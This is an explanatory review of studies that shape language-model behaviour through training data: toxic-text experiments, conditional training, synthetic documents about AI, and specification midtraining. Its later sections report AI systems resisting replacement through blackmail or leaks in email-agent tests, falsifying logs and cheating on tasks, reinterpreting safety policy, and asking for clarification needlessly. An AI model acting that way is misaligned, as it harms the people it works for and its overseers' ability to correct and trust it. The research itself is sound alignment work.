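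To test this on real text, the team trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text from the C4 dataset. They added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content, so that these made up from 0 to 25 per cent of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including activation steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text. The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts and the one trained with 10 per cent. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

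| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
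| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic. With any of the corrections it was less toxic than the other model, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference to either. Steering worked best when about ten per cent of the training data came from 4chan, and with more 4chan text the steered models became more toxic again.

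Medium and strong steering also raised the loss more in the model trained on 4chan posts, so comparing the models at similar losses is fairer. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave lower toxicity than strong steering of the other model and raised the loss much less. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the other gave similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) at nearly the same loss. The 4chan models had also trained on more text in total, because the team added the posts without removing any C4 text. The results support keeping some bad text only if the developer then applies a correction that works.

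### Keeping documents with a label

Labelling text as good or bad lets a model learn from the bad text without imitating it by default. Researchers had already used this method, called conditional training, for other tasks. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the whole of pretraining. A classifier scored every sentence, and a special token before the sentence marked it as good or bad, depending on whether its score reached a threshold. The model then trained on all the sentences and labels by ordinary next-token prediction.

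To generate text, the researchers gave the model the "good" token and let it continue. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that, in the toxicity and personal-information tests, they set the probability of both special tokens to zero during generation. This meant the model could not produce the "bad" token partway through and continue from there.

Labels work because a model trained on unlabelled text learns a blend of good and bad text:

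P(text) = P(good) × P(text | good) + P(bad) × P(text | bad)

A model trained on sentences labelled "good" or "bad" learns a separate distribution for each label, and the "good" token makes it generate from the "good" distribution. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 sentences are toxic, and the classifier labels 18 of them "bad" and all the other sentences "good". A model that copies the frequencies in its training text will produce toxic sentences 2 per cent of the time if trained without labels. If trained with labels, it will produce them about 0.2 per cent of the time after the "good" token, because only 2 of the 982 sentences with that label are toxic. Filtering out the 18 sentences would give the same rate, but the model would learn nothing from them.

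Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training on models with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion training tokens. It lowered the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a style guide for Python code. The same classifiers or rule checkers labelled the training text and scored the results, so the scores would not count any bad text they missed.

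Filtering was a strong competitor to conditional training and beat it on code style. To compare the models' general abilities, the researchers measured how far their predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. By this measure, filtering did worst of all the methods for personal information and code. But the measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, and filtering did better than conditional training on a test of solving programming problems. The experiments therefore give only mixed support to the objection that filtering harms ability.

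Labels worked best when they were present from the beginning. With the same total amount of text, the score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 when the whole dataset had labels, 0.0018 when only the second half did, and 0.0023 when only the last tenth did. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would produce bad text. After ten rounds, the models pretrained with labels still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but their scores had worsened with each round without levelling off.

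### Predicting the label during generation

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined a label with rewritten text. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. In pages they classed as unsafe, they inserted copies of a warning token at random positions, equal to 5 per cent of the text's length. The model therefore learned to predict the token when the surrounding text was harmful.

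The model's prediction of this token then serves as a harm detector while it writes an answer. The method, Safe Beam Search, keeps several partial answers at once and repeats these steps for every token:

1. Extend each partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, calculate the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half of the answers with the highest probabilities.
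4. Keep the most probable of the remaining answers under the model's ordinary predictions.

The search compares answers with one another, not with a fixed standard of safety, so if every candidate is harmful, it still keeps the less harmful half. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes an extra safeguard, in which the developer stops generation and substitutes a prepared safe reply if the model produces the warning token. The study also found that when safety data and tags came earlier in pretraining, models answered harmless requests more helpfully but refused slightly more of them.

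Maini and colleagues rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into articles about why such requests are wrong.

After pretraining, the study fine-tuned all the models as assistants, using some safety examples. All the models then refused nearly all harmful requests. Further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems weakened the safety training more in some models than in others. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training and, where the study reports it, the average score on nine general benchmarks.

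| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Adding rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Complete method, with the warning token | 8.4% | – |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The filtered model did not do noticeably worse on general benchmarks, though these may not cover the subjects the filter removed.

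The researchers added the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education in a fixed order, so the table does not show how much each would help by itself. They separately tested when to introduce the warning token. After the mathematics training, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded if they had introduced it only during fine-tuning, compared with about 8 per cent if it had been in the pretraining text.

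### What a model expects an AI to do

These methods reduce the harmful text that a model produces. Training data may also affect how a model acts in its role as an AI system. A base model, which has had no post-training, only continues text. If the prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what such a character would do. It can draw on anything in its training text about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that might deceive their developers. Self-fulfilling misalignment occurs when a model behaves badly because it has learned to predict that AIs behave badly.

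In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by changing the text about AI that models saw during pretraining. They use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when asked to act as a given character. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents during midtraining.

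The researchers trained four main models. They trained the first on unfiltered text. For the second, they used a list of keywords to remove most documents about AI, and replaced them with other documents from the same collection. They trained the other two on unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems making either good or bad choices in dangerous situations. These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries.

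The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources. The remaining 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents and served as a held-out test.

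The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over several wordings and both orders of the options. It also includes models that received the synthetic documents only late in training. The results after post-training were obtained without a system prompt (an instruction that sets the model's role).

| Training text | Article questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
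|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |
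| Filtered, with aligned documents throughout | 4 | 4 | 16 | 13 |

Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent, and adding aligned documents lowered it to 9 per cent. The improvement was as large on the held-out questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers to the situations in the documents. However, the held-out questions had the same format, author and general subject as the others, so they tested only whether the improvement extended to new examples of the same kind of behaviour.

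The filtering result does not show that negative stories about AI were the cause. The filter removed any document containing terms such as "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that mentioned a robot or an AI together with a word such as "dangerous". The removed documents made up 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text and included many neutral articles. The model trained without them may have behaved differently because it knew much less about AI in general. Its answers on personality tests were closer to random, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

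The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is also weak evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. A model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent, as would one that always chose the first option. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which may explain part of its score. The misaligned documents added late give clearer evidence, because they raised the rate to between 60 and 74 per cent, well above chance.

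### Results after post-training

All the models in the table went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which included safety examples. This training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. With the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the unfiltered model made misaligned choices on 34 per cent of the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had seen aligned documents throughout. Post-training made that second model slightly worse when it had no system prompt. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples covered requests for dangerous or offensive material rather than AI systems deceiving people or seeking power.

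Adding aligned documents removed most of the benefit of filtering. When both models had these documents and no system prompt, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. A developer who can add suitable documents may therefore gain little from removing ordinary discussion of AI.

Adding documents late takes less compute, because a developer can start from an existing model. Adding them only during midtraining gave about half of the improvement from adding them throughout when there was no system prompt, and about four-fifths with the prompt above. Adding them after midtraining did nearly as well as adding them throughout. This final stage used one billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from replay data (text repeated from midtraining to limit forgetting). It is puzzling that the effects of this later, shorter stage lasted better than those of midtraining.

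More surprisingly, a model that saw the misaligned documents throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model, 27 per cent compared with 35. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct, as in the experiment with 4chan posts. But models that saw the documents only late stayed worse than the unfiltered model after the same post-training. Any benefit from bad examples therefore seems to depend on when the model sees them.

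Adding aligned documents to unfiltered text lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47 per cent. Adding the documents throughout training lowered accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66 to 55 per cent, while adding them late in training lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 53 to 47 per cent. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs with other random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

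### Stories that did not work

Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of stories during midtraining. One had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. They wanted to build good associations with a name that had no previous ones, and then ask the model to act as that character.

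Both collections worked much worse than the synthetic documents about dangerous situations. When asked to act as the special-token character, the model did make fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, but it had trained on filtered text, which may explain part of the improvement.

The stories may not have worked because too much of their text described scenery and plot and too little described AI behaviour, even though the first collection had about 880 million tokens and the second about 350 million. In that case, shorter and denser stories might work. Another possible explanation is that the stories mostly described ordinary situations, while the successful documents closely resembled the test questions. If documents have to resemble the questions, the large improvement in the main experiment is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

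Other results suggest that the effect was fairly narrow. Adding aligned documents reduced some undesirable traits on a personality test of base models, but post-training removed most of the differences. The added documents also gave no protection against later fine-tuning on harmful advice in one subject, which made all the models behave badly in other subjects. But the aligned behaviour survived further training on about 730 million tokens of programming examples and multiple-choice questions.

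### A test on a larger model

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The team trained one copy of the pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another on the same amount of the misaligned documents. A third copy was trained on neither set.

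The team then trained all three copies with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. Afterwards, the three models scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in general ability should not have affected the comparison.

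As expected, the model trained on aligned documents made the best choices on the questions written by Tice and colleagues, followed by the model with no added documents and then the one trained on misaligned documents. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three models made far fewer misaligned choices than Tice and colleagues' models had, which left less room for improvement.

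The pattern disappeared in conversations that were less like the documents. Models trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar scores on five of seven chat tests, including one based on real conversations in which models tended to deceive users. Those trained on aligned documents behaved better on a test in which a model could blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but worse on a test of whether the model cared about human well-being in difficult decisions.

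Both of these models did at least as well as the one with no added documents on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI alignment may make the topic more prominent in the model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the model with no added documents received no extra training in their place. Comparison with a model trained on 340 million tokens about another subject would have shown whether the topic mattered.

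The team also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. Some tests checked whether an agent would secretly break rules, and others gave it programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The model trained on aligned documents did best on a test of whether agents falsify logs and worst on a test of checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

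### Why the results differ

Both studies found that the documents affect choices in situations like those in the documents. OpenAI's negative results came from longer conversations and agentic tasks, which Tice and colleagues did not test, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Several other differences make the studies hard to compare.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
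| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Added documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late | 0.34 billion tokens after pretraining |
| Ordinary text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Supervised and preference training, with safety examples | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
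| Tests | Two-option questions and personality tests | Two-option questions, chat and agentic tasks |

The number of synthetic tokens probably does not explain the weak results by itself. In Tice and colleagues' base models, only 500 million tokens at the very end of training produced the largest changes. But OpenAI's model may have had far more pretraining, and OpenAI's team acknowledges that 340 million tokens might not have been enough.

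Alternatively, the documents may have taught the model what to choose in a certain kind of scenario without giving it a general disposition. This would explain why the effect faded as the tests became less similar to the documents. It is also consistent with the failure of the story collections, which were less like the test questions.

Reinforcement learning may have hidden a broader effect by overriding earlier differences in how the models behaved in conversation, but not in how they answered the two-option questions. As this training went on, scores on most of the chat tests improved whichever documents the model had seen, while scores on the two-option questions stayed flat or fell slightly for the models that had seen aligned documents or none. OpenAI tracked the models only after adding the documents and starting reinforcement learning, so testing them before post-training would help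 separate this explanation from the previous one.

The documents may also make a model better at recognising safety tests. Many of them describe AI systems in artificial-looking dilemmas much like the test questions, so a model could learn to behave well in such dilemmas without changing how it acts in ordinary use. OpenAI did not control for this, and Tice and colleagues' tests cannot rule it out because every question presents an obvious moral choice.

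Both studies relied mainly on scenarios in which an AI chooses between a good action and a bad one, so they don't establish what other kinds of document could do. OpenAI also proposes training on documents that describe a model's intended behaviour and show how to reason about it. This training might generalise better to situations that the scenarios don't cover.

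## Explaining the intended values before fine-tuning

The documents about intended behaviour that OpenAI proposed could correct a weakness of fine-tuning on demonstrations. A demonstration shows an assistant's answer but often doesn't establish its motive, which here means only the rule that would account for its choices. For example, an assistant's refusal to forge a signature fits both a general concern for honesty and a narrow rule about signatures. Both motives produce the same answer in training, but only the concern for honesty would stop the model from falsifying a log. As in the example of two rules and Bayes' rule, such demonstrations don't change the odds between the motives that earlier training established. Training on the documents before fine-tuning could therefore determine which motive the model adopts.

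### From specification to fine-tuning

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, turned this idea into a training method. Their work came from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The method has four steps:

1. Write a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave and, ideally, why. OpenAI calls its own specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.
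2. Use a language model to generate a large and varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the specification.
3. Train the model on these documents by next-token prediction.
4. Fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the specification says.

The conversations in the last step can cover only a small part of the specification. Fine-tuning is meant to link the conversations to the principles in the documents, so that the model also follows those principles where it has no examples. Unlike most of Tice and colleagues' documents, these documents explain the intended behaviour as well as showing it.

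### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

In a simple test, Li and colleagues used conversations in which an assistant states its taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for cheap, widely available things or a liking for American things. The team trained one copy of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on documents about a specification that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents about a specification that explained them by attachment to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

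The copies generalised differently. The first tended to prefer the more affordable option in art, transport and fashion, and the second tended to take pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that were trained on the documents and given general instruction training, but not trained on the cheese conversations, showed these values less.

That last comparison matters because documents praising affordability might make a model favour cheap things whatever its later training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two effects with this formula:

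interaction = score(documents and cheese) − score(cheese only) − score(documents only) + score(neither)

Suppose the documents raise the score for preferring affordable things from 0.50 to 0.60 without the cheese conversations, and from 0.50 to 0.70 with them. The interaction is the difference between these two increases, 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. A positive interaction means that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations. If the interaction is zero, the documents had the same effect with or without the conversations.

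Baines and colleagues tested two values on six models, giving twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Mistral Nemo model had the largest interaction for affordability (0.20) and almost none for America (0.01), while the Llama model had the largest for America (0.16) and none for affordability. The repeat was approximate, because the team had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring, and they trained each model only once. It still suggests that the clean result in the original experiment depends a good deal on the model.

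### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In the agentic misalignment tests, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information. The specification for this experiment discussed how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

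The fine-tuning data were single exchanges with a user, with no tools or emails, so the test was very different from the training. The main baseline was fine-tuning on the same kind of exchange, with written reasoning before each answer, but without the documents. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
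| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone or the conversations alone did not come close to these last figures. When Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released, they measured 3 and 11 per cent for the combined method, so the result does not depend on one team's testing. Unlike the cheese models, the Qwen models had received assistant training before they were trained on the documents.

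The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Training Qwen3 on the documents first matched the results of fine-tuning alone with about a tenth as many examples when the examples included reasoning, and about a sixtieth as many when they did not. But with enough reasoning examples, fine-tuning alone also brought Qwen3's misalignment close to zero, so the test could not show whether the documents still helped at that point.

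### Which specifications worked best

A developer can write a specification that only lists rules or one that also explains the values behind them. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each, and the third split each rule into many subrules to match the second in length. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

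Both longer specifications produced less misalignment than the bare rules. Adding reasons reduced one failure more than adding subrules did. In this failure, a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

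Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that training on reasons had a similar benefit for Anthropic's own models. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave. Although the situations closely resembled the test, the misalignment rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, gave similar results even though these conversations were much less like the test.

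The team then trained on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. The stories helped even though none targeted the test situations, whereas Tice and colleagues' story collections had done little. No experiment has compared the two sets of stories, and outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude because its base models are not public.

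### The dispatcher test

In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues tested how much imperfection in the fine-tuning data the method can tolerate. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign trade runs to the crews of trading ships, so that the model would have few relevant associations from pretraining. Some of their documents describe dispatchers who apply a charter exactly, and others describe dispatchers who maximise profit.

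Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if its skill at least equals the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. If crews tie, the dispatcher compares days since each crew's last run, then deferrals that quarter, then registry rank. The charter has no rule about cost. Each run pays a fixed sum, so a dispatcher who wants the most profit chooses the cheapest crew.

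In one fine-tuning example, the run has a difficulty of 4. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5 and the other four crews have 3 or less, so only Kest qualifies. Kest also has the lowest total quote, at 405 coins, and the next lowest is 510. The example is ambiguous because Kest is the correct answer whether the motive is to follow the charter or to make a profit. If Kest had asked for 200 coins more, the charter would still have required Kest, but the crew at 510 would have been the most profitable choice. The test episodes all have this kind of conflict.

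The experiment used three kinds of model. One trained on charter documents and another on profit documents, each mixed with an equal amount of replay data, while a control trained only on ordinary text. All three then received general instruction training and fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments. In some runs every assignment was ambiguous, and in others the researchers replaced 164 of them (2 per cent) with assignments that clearly favoured one motive.

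The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters. The table shows how often it chose the charter's crew after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favouring profit | 2% favouring the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Ordinary text (control) | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples were all ambiguous, the documents largely determined the model's motive. But 164 examples that favoured profit cut charter choices from 90 to 13 per cent, only eight points above the control model. The effect was weaker in the other direction. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents still chose profit a little more often, in 46 per cent of cases against 38, although Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing both ways.

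Training on more documents gave little protection against the conflicting examples. After a billion tokens of midtraining, the model made the charter choice 89 per cent of the time when fine-tuned on ambiguous examples and 17 per cent when fine-tuned on conflicting ones. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the rate fell from 75 to 5 per cent, slightly below the control model's final 10 per cent. The documents never had an effect on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Including examples of both kinds, each making up 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data, also removed most of the documents' effect.

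The conflicting examples made GLM-4.5-Air sensitive to price as well. With only ambiguous examples, it kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive. After the 164 examples that favoured profit, it chose the charter's crew much less often as the price difference grew.

The 164 short examples could outweigh 190 million tokens because they were the only fine-tuning data that distinguished between the two motives. The other 8,028 examples fit both. Some of Warstadt and colleagues' RoBERTa models also switched rules when only a very small share of the examples was decisive.

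The test was also severe in that every conflicting example showed the wrong choice in the same task as the test and in much the same format. Mistakes in a developer's real data might be scattered over many tasks, but a flawed reward or careless instructions could produce this kind of consistent error.

The documents gave more protection when Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with email agents. They replaced some of the good conversations with ones that contradicted the specification. With no such conversations, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions in 6 per cent of cases if it had trained on the documents and 44 per cent if it had not. When 2 per cent of the conversations contradicted the specification, the rates were 31 and 65 per cent. At 20 per cent, the model trained on the documents was as misaligned as the original model. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent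 of the conversations contradicted the specification.

Li and colleagues had reported that misalignment in Qwen2.5 rose more gradually as bad conversations were added. However, their curve began at about 50 per cent misalignment with no bad conversations, while their main result for the same condition was 5 per cent. A retrained model and the released model both matched the lower figure, so the original curve probably understated how much harm the bad conversations did.

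### Rules without demonstrations

The method would be most useful if a developer could describe a behaviour in documents and then leave it out of fine-tuning, because no set of demonstrations can cover every situation a model will meet. Baines and colleagues tested whether this works with the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. The documents covered all seven, but two of the rules, the weekly limit on runs and the comparison of deferrals, never decided an answer in the fine-tuning examples. This time all the fine-tuning examples clearly favoured the charter.

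The control models learned the five demonstrated rules as well as the models with charter documents did, so the documents were unnecessary for those rules. On the two undemonstrated rules, charter documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Both models therefore learned something about these rules from the documents, but still broke them about half the time or more.

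Part of that gain came from demonstrations in the documents themselves. About half of the charter documents contained a worked case with named crews and figures, and the rest only described the dispatchers' practice. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with the same number of tokens of description, the gain shrank in both models, by "a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma. The wording leaves it unclear whether these are the shares lost or kept.

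In a related test, versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma were compared after ambiguous fine-tuning. The control model chose the charter's crew in 22 per cent of cases, and the model given the usual documents did so in 65 per cent. A model given the documents with the worked cases removed for every rule did so in 37 per cent. Description alone had some effect, but much less than description with examples.

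A second invented setting produced a worse result. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned models on programs that used four of the rules and tested whether the models followed four others that had appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air used these other rules in 75 per cent of the problems where they applied before fine-tuning, 68 per cent after 256 examples and 50 per cent after 1,024. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate fell from 48 to 9 per cent. Fine-tuning on part of the specification made the models less likely to follow the rest. This may be because they learned to imitate the example programs closely, including the absence of the other rules.

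These results are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' success with email agents, where the training conversations also lacked the situations in the test, but the two cases may involve different kinds of generalisation. A model that has learned to accept its own replacement calmly in conversation can apply the same attitude when it handles email. But a model that knows a dispatcher prefers crews with fewer runs cannot work out from this, or from a broader value, that deferrals come before registry rank. It has to recall that rule from the documents. This explanation would fit the finding that specifications with reasons do better than bare rules, but Baines and colleagues did not compare charters with and without reasons.

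### Reinforcement learning in place of examples

Baines and colleagues also tried replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments. This required a model that could already reason well, so they used a method they call grafting. They trained a Gemma 4 base model with 26 billion parameters on the documents, calculated how its weights had changed, and added those changes to Google's finished assistant model.

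In their full results, the grafted charter model chose the charter's crew in 40 per cent of cases after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, compared with 20 per cent for the control. Their main text gives a larger gain, of 34 per cent. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 per cent, and both models mostly chose profit. The reward fitted both motives equally well, so it did not directly train the models to prefer profit. Before any of this training, the charter model chose profit slightly more often than the charter, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened that tendency.

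Written reasoning helped somewhat. In the reasoning model, the charter documents moderately increased charter choices before reinforcement learning, and 256 steps of training reduced this gain slightly. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements survived reinforcement learning, but their training included environments designed to teach harmless behaviour, whereas Baines and colleagues' reward did not favour the charter over profit.

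### Tests on Gemini and on compassion for animals

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They began with a list of desirable traits, generated documents about a world in which Gemini has these traits, and fine-tuned on conversations in which an assistant shows them. The conversations were all single-turn and mostly involved difficult advice. The tests included long conversations with a simulated user suffering from delusions, tasks that tempted an agent to break rules, and an automated auditor that spent five turns trying to provoke the model into acting against one of the traits.

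Fine-tuning on the conversations improved the results on every safety test, by varying amounts. Training on the documents helped on most tests and often added to the benefit of the conversations. General abilities hardly changed in the final version, but the team had spent many weeks on attempts that failed or badly damaged those abilities. They think it helped to start from a pretrained model, because training a finished assistant on the documents could make it forget skills such as using tools.

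Early on, the team tried to encourage suitable caution by writing conversations in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each conversation was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Almost every example had called for caution, so the data did not show when it was unnecessary. The specification that worked best explained how to balance the intended traits and when not to apply them, though the team did not test the effect of this guidance separately.

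In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether a value taught through documents survives training on other subjects. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama assistant on about 2,500 documents that linked animal welfare with good outcomes. For comparison, they trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A different language model then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about the treatment of animals.

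| Further training on unrelated instructions | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The large initial lead had disappeared after 5,000 examples unrelated to animals. The lead is also poor evidence that documents teach values better than conversations do, because the documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. The score also doesn't measure compassion alone. It rose for the copy trained on questions and answers during the unrelated training, perhaps because that training improved its answers in general.

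Some of the effect did spread and last. In a separate comparison, models trained on documents about animals showed more compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density, even after further instruction training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the main effect faded because they added the documents to a finished assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model. Li and colleagues' email agents are a partial counterexample, since they were also finished assistants. But their later training conversations demonstrated the values in the documents, whereas the later training in the animal study did nothing to reinforce them.

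### Stating a value and acting on it

The method has therefore worked best when fine-tuning demonstrates the specified values and contains little that contradicts them. Otherwise, a model can still accurately describe values that no longer guide its decisions. Baines and colleagues gave chat tests to the two GLM-4.5-Air models that had followed the charter 90 and 13 per cent of the time. The models did about equally well on a quiz about the charter's rules. They recited the rules at similar rates when asked how they would choose a crew, and both sometimes applied them to unrelated problems, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses. They were also about equally likely to say they would put a fairness rule above profit.

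Forgetting that the charter exists does not explain the difference. The researchers tried prompts reminding charter-trained Gemma models that they were AI dispatchers or that they should follow the charter, but neither reminder had a significant effect. Only a prompt that set out the charter's rules in full clearly increased charter choices. Adding phrases about the charter to the fine-tuning answers had no strong effect.

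In its written thoughts after reinforcement learning, the reasoning model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest crew. It sometimes quoted phrases that had appeared only in the documents. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or disregarded them.

Google DeepMind saw the same gap during development. The first Gemini models trained on documents could list the desired traits when asked for important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Their behaviour improved only with later versions of the data. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learn the contents of Claude's constitution better from documents than from the same material in chat form, but they warn that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it.

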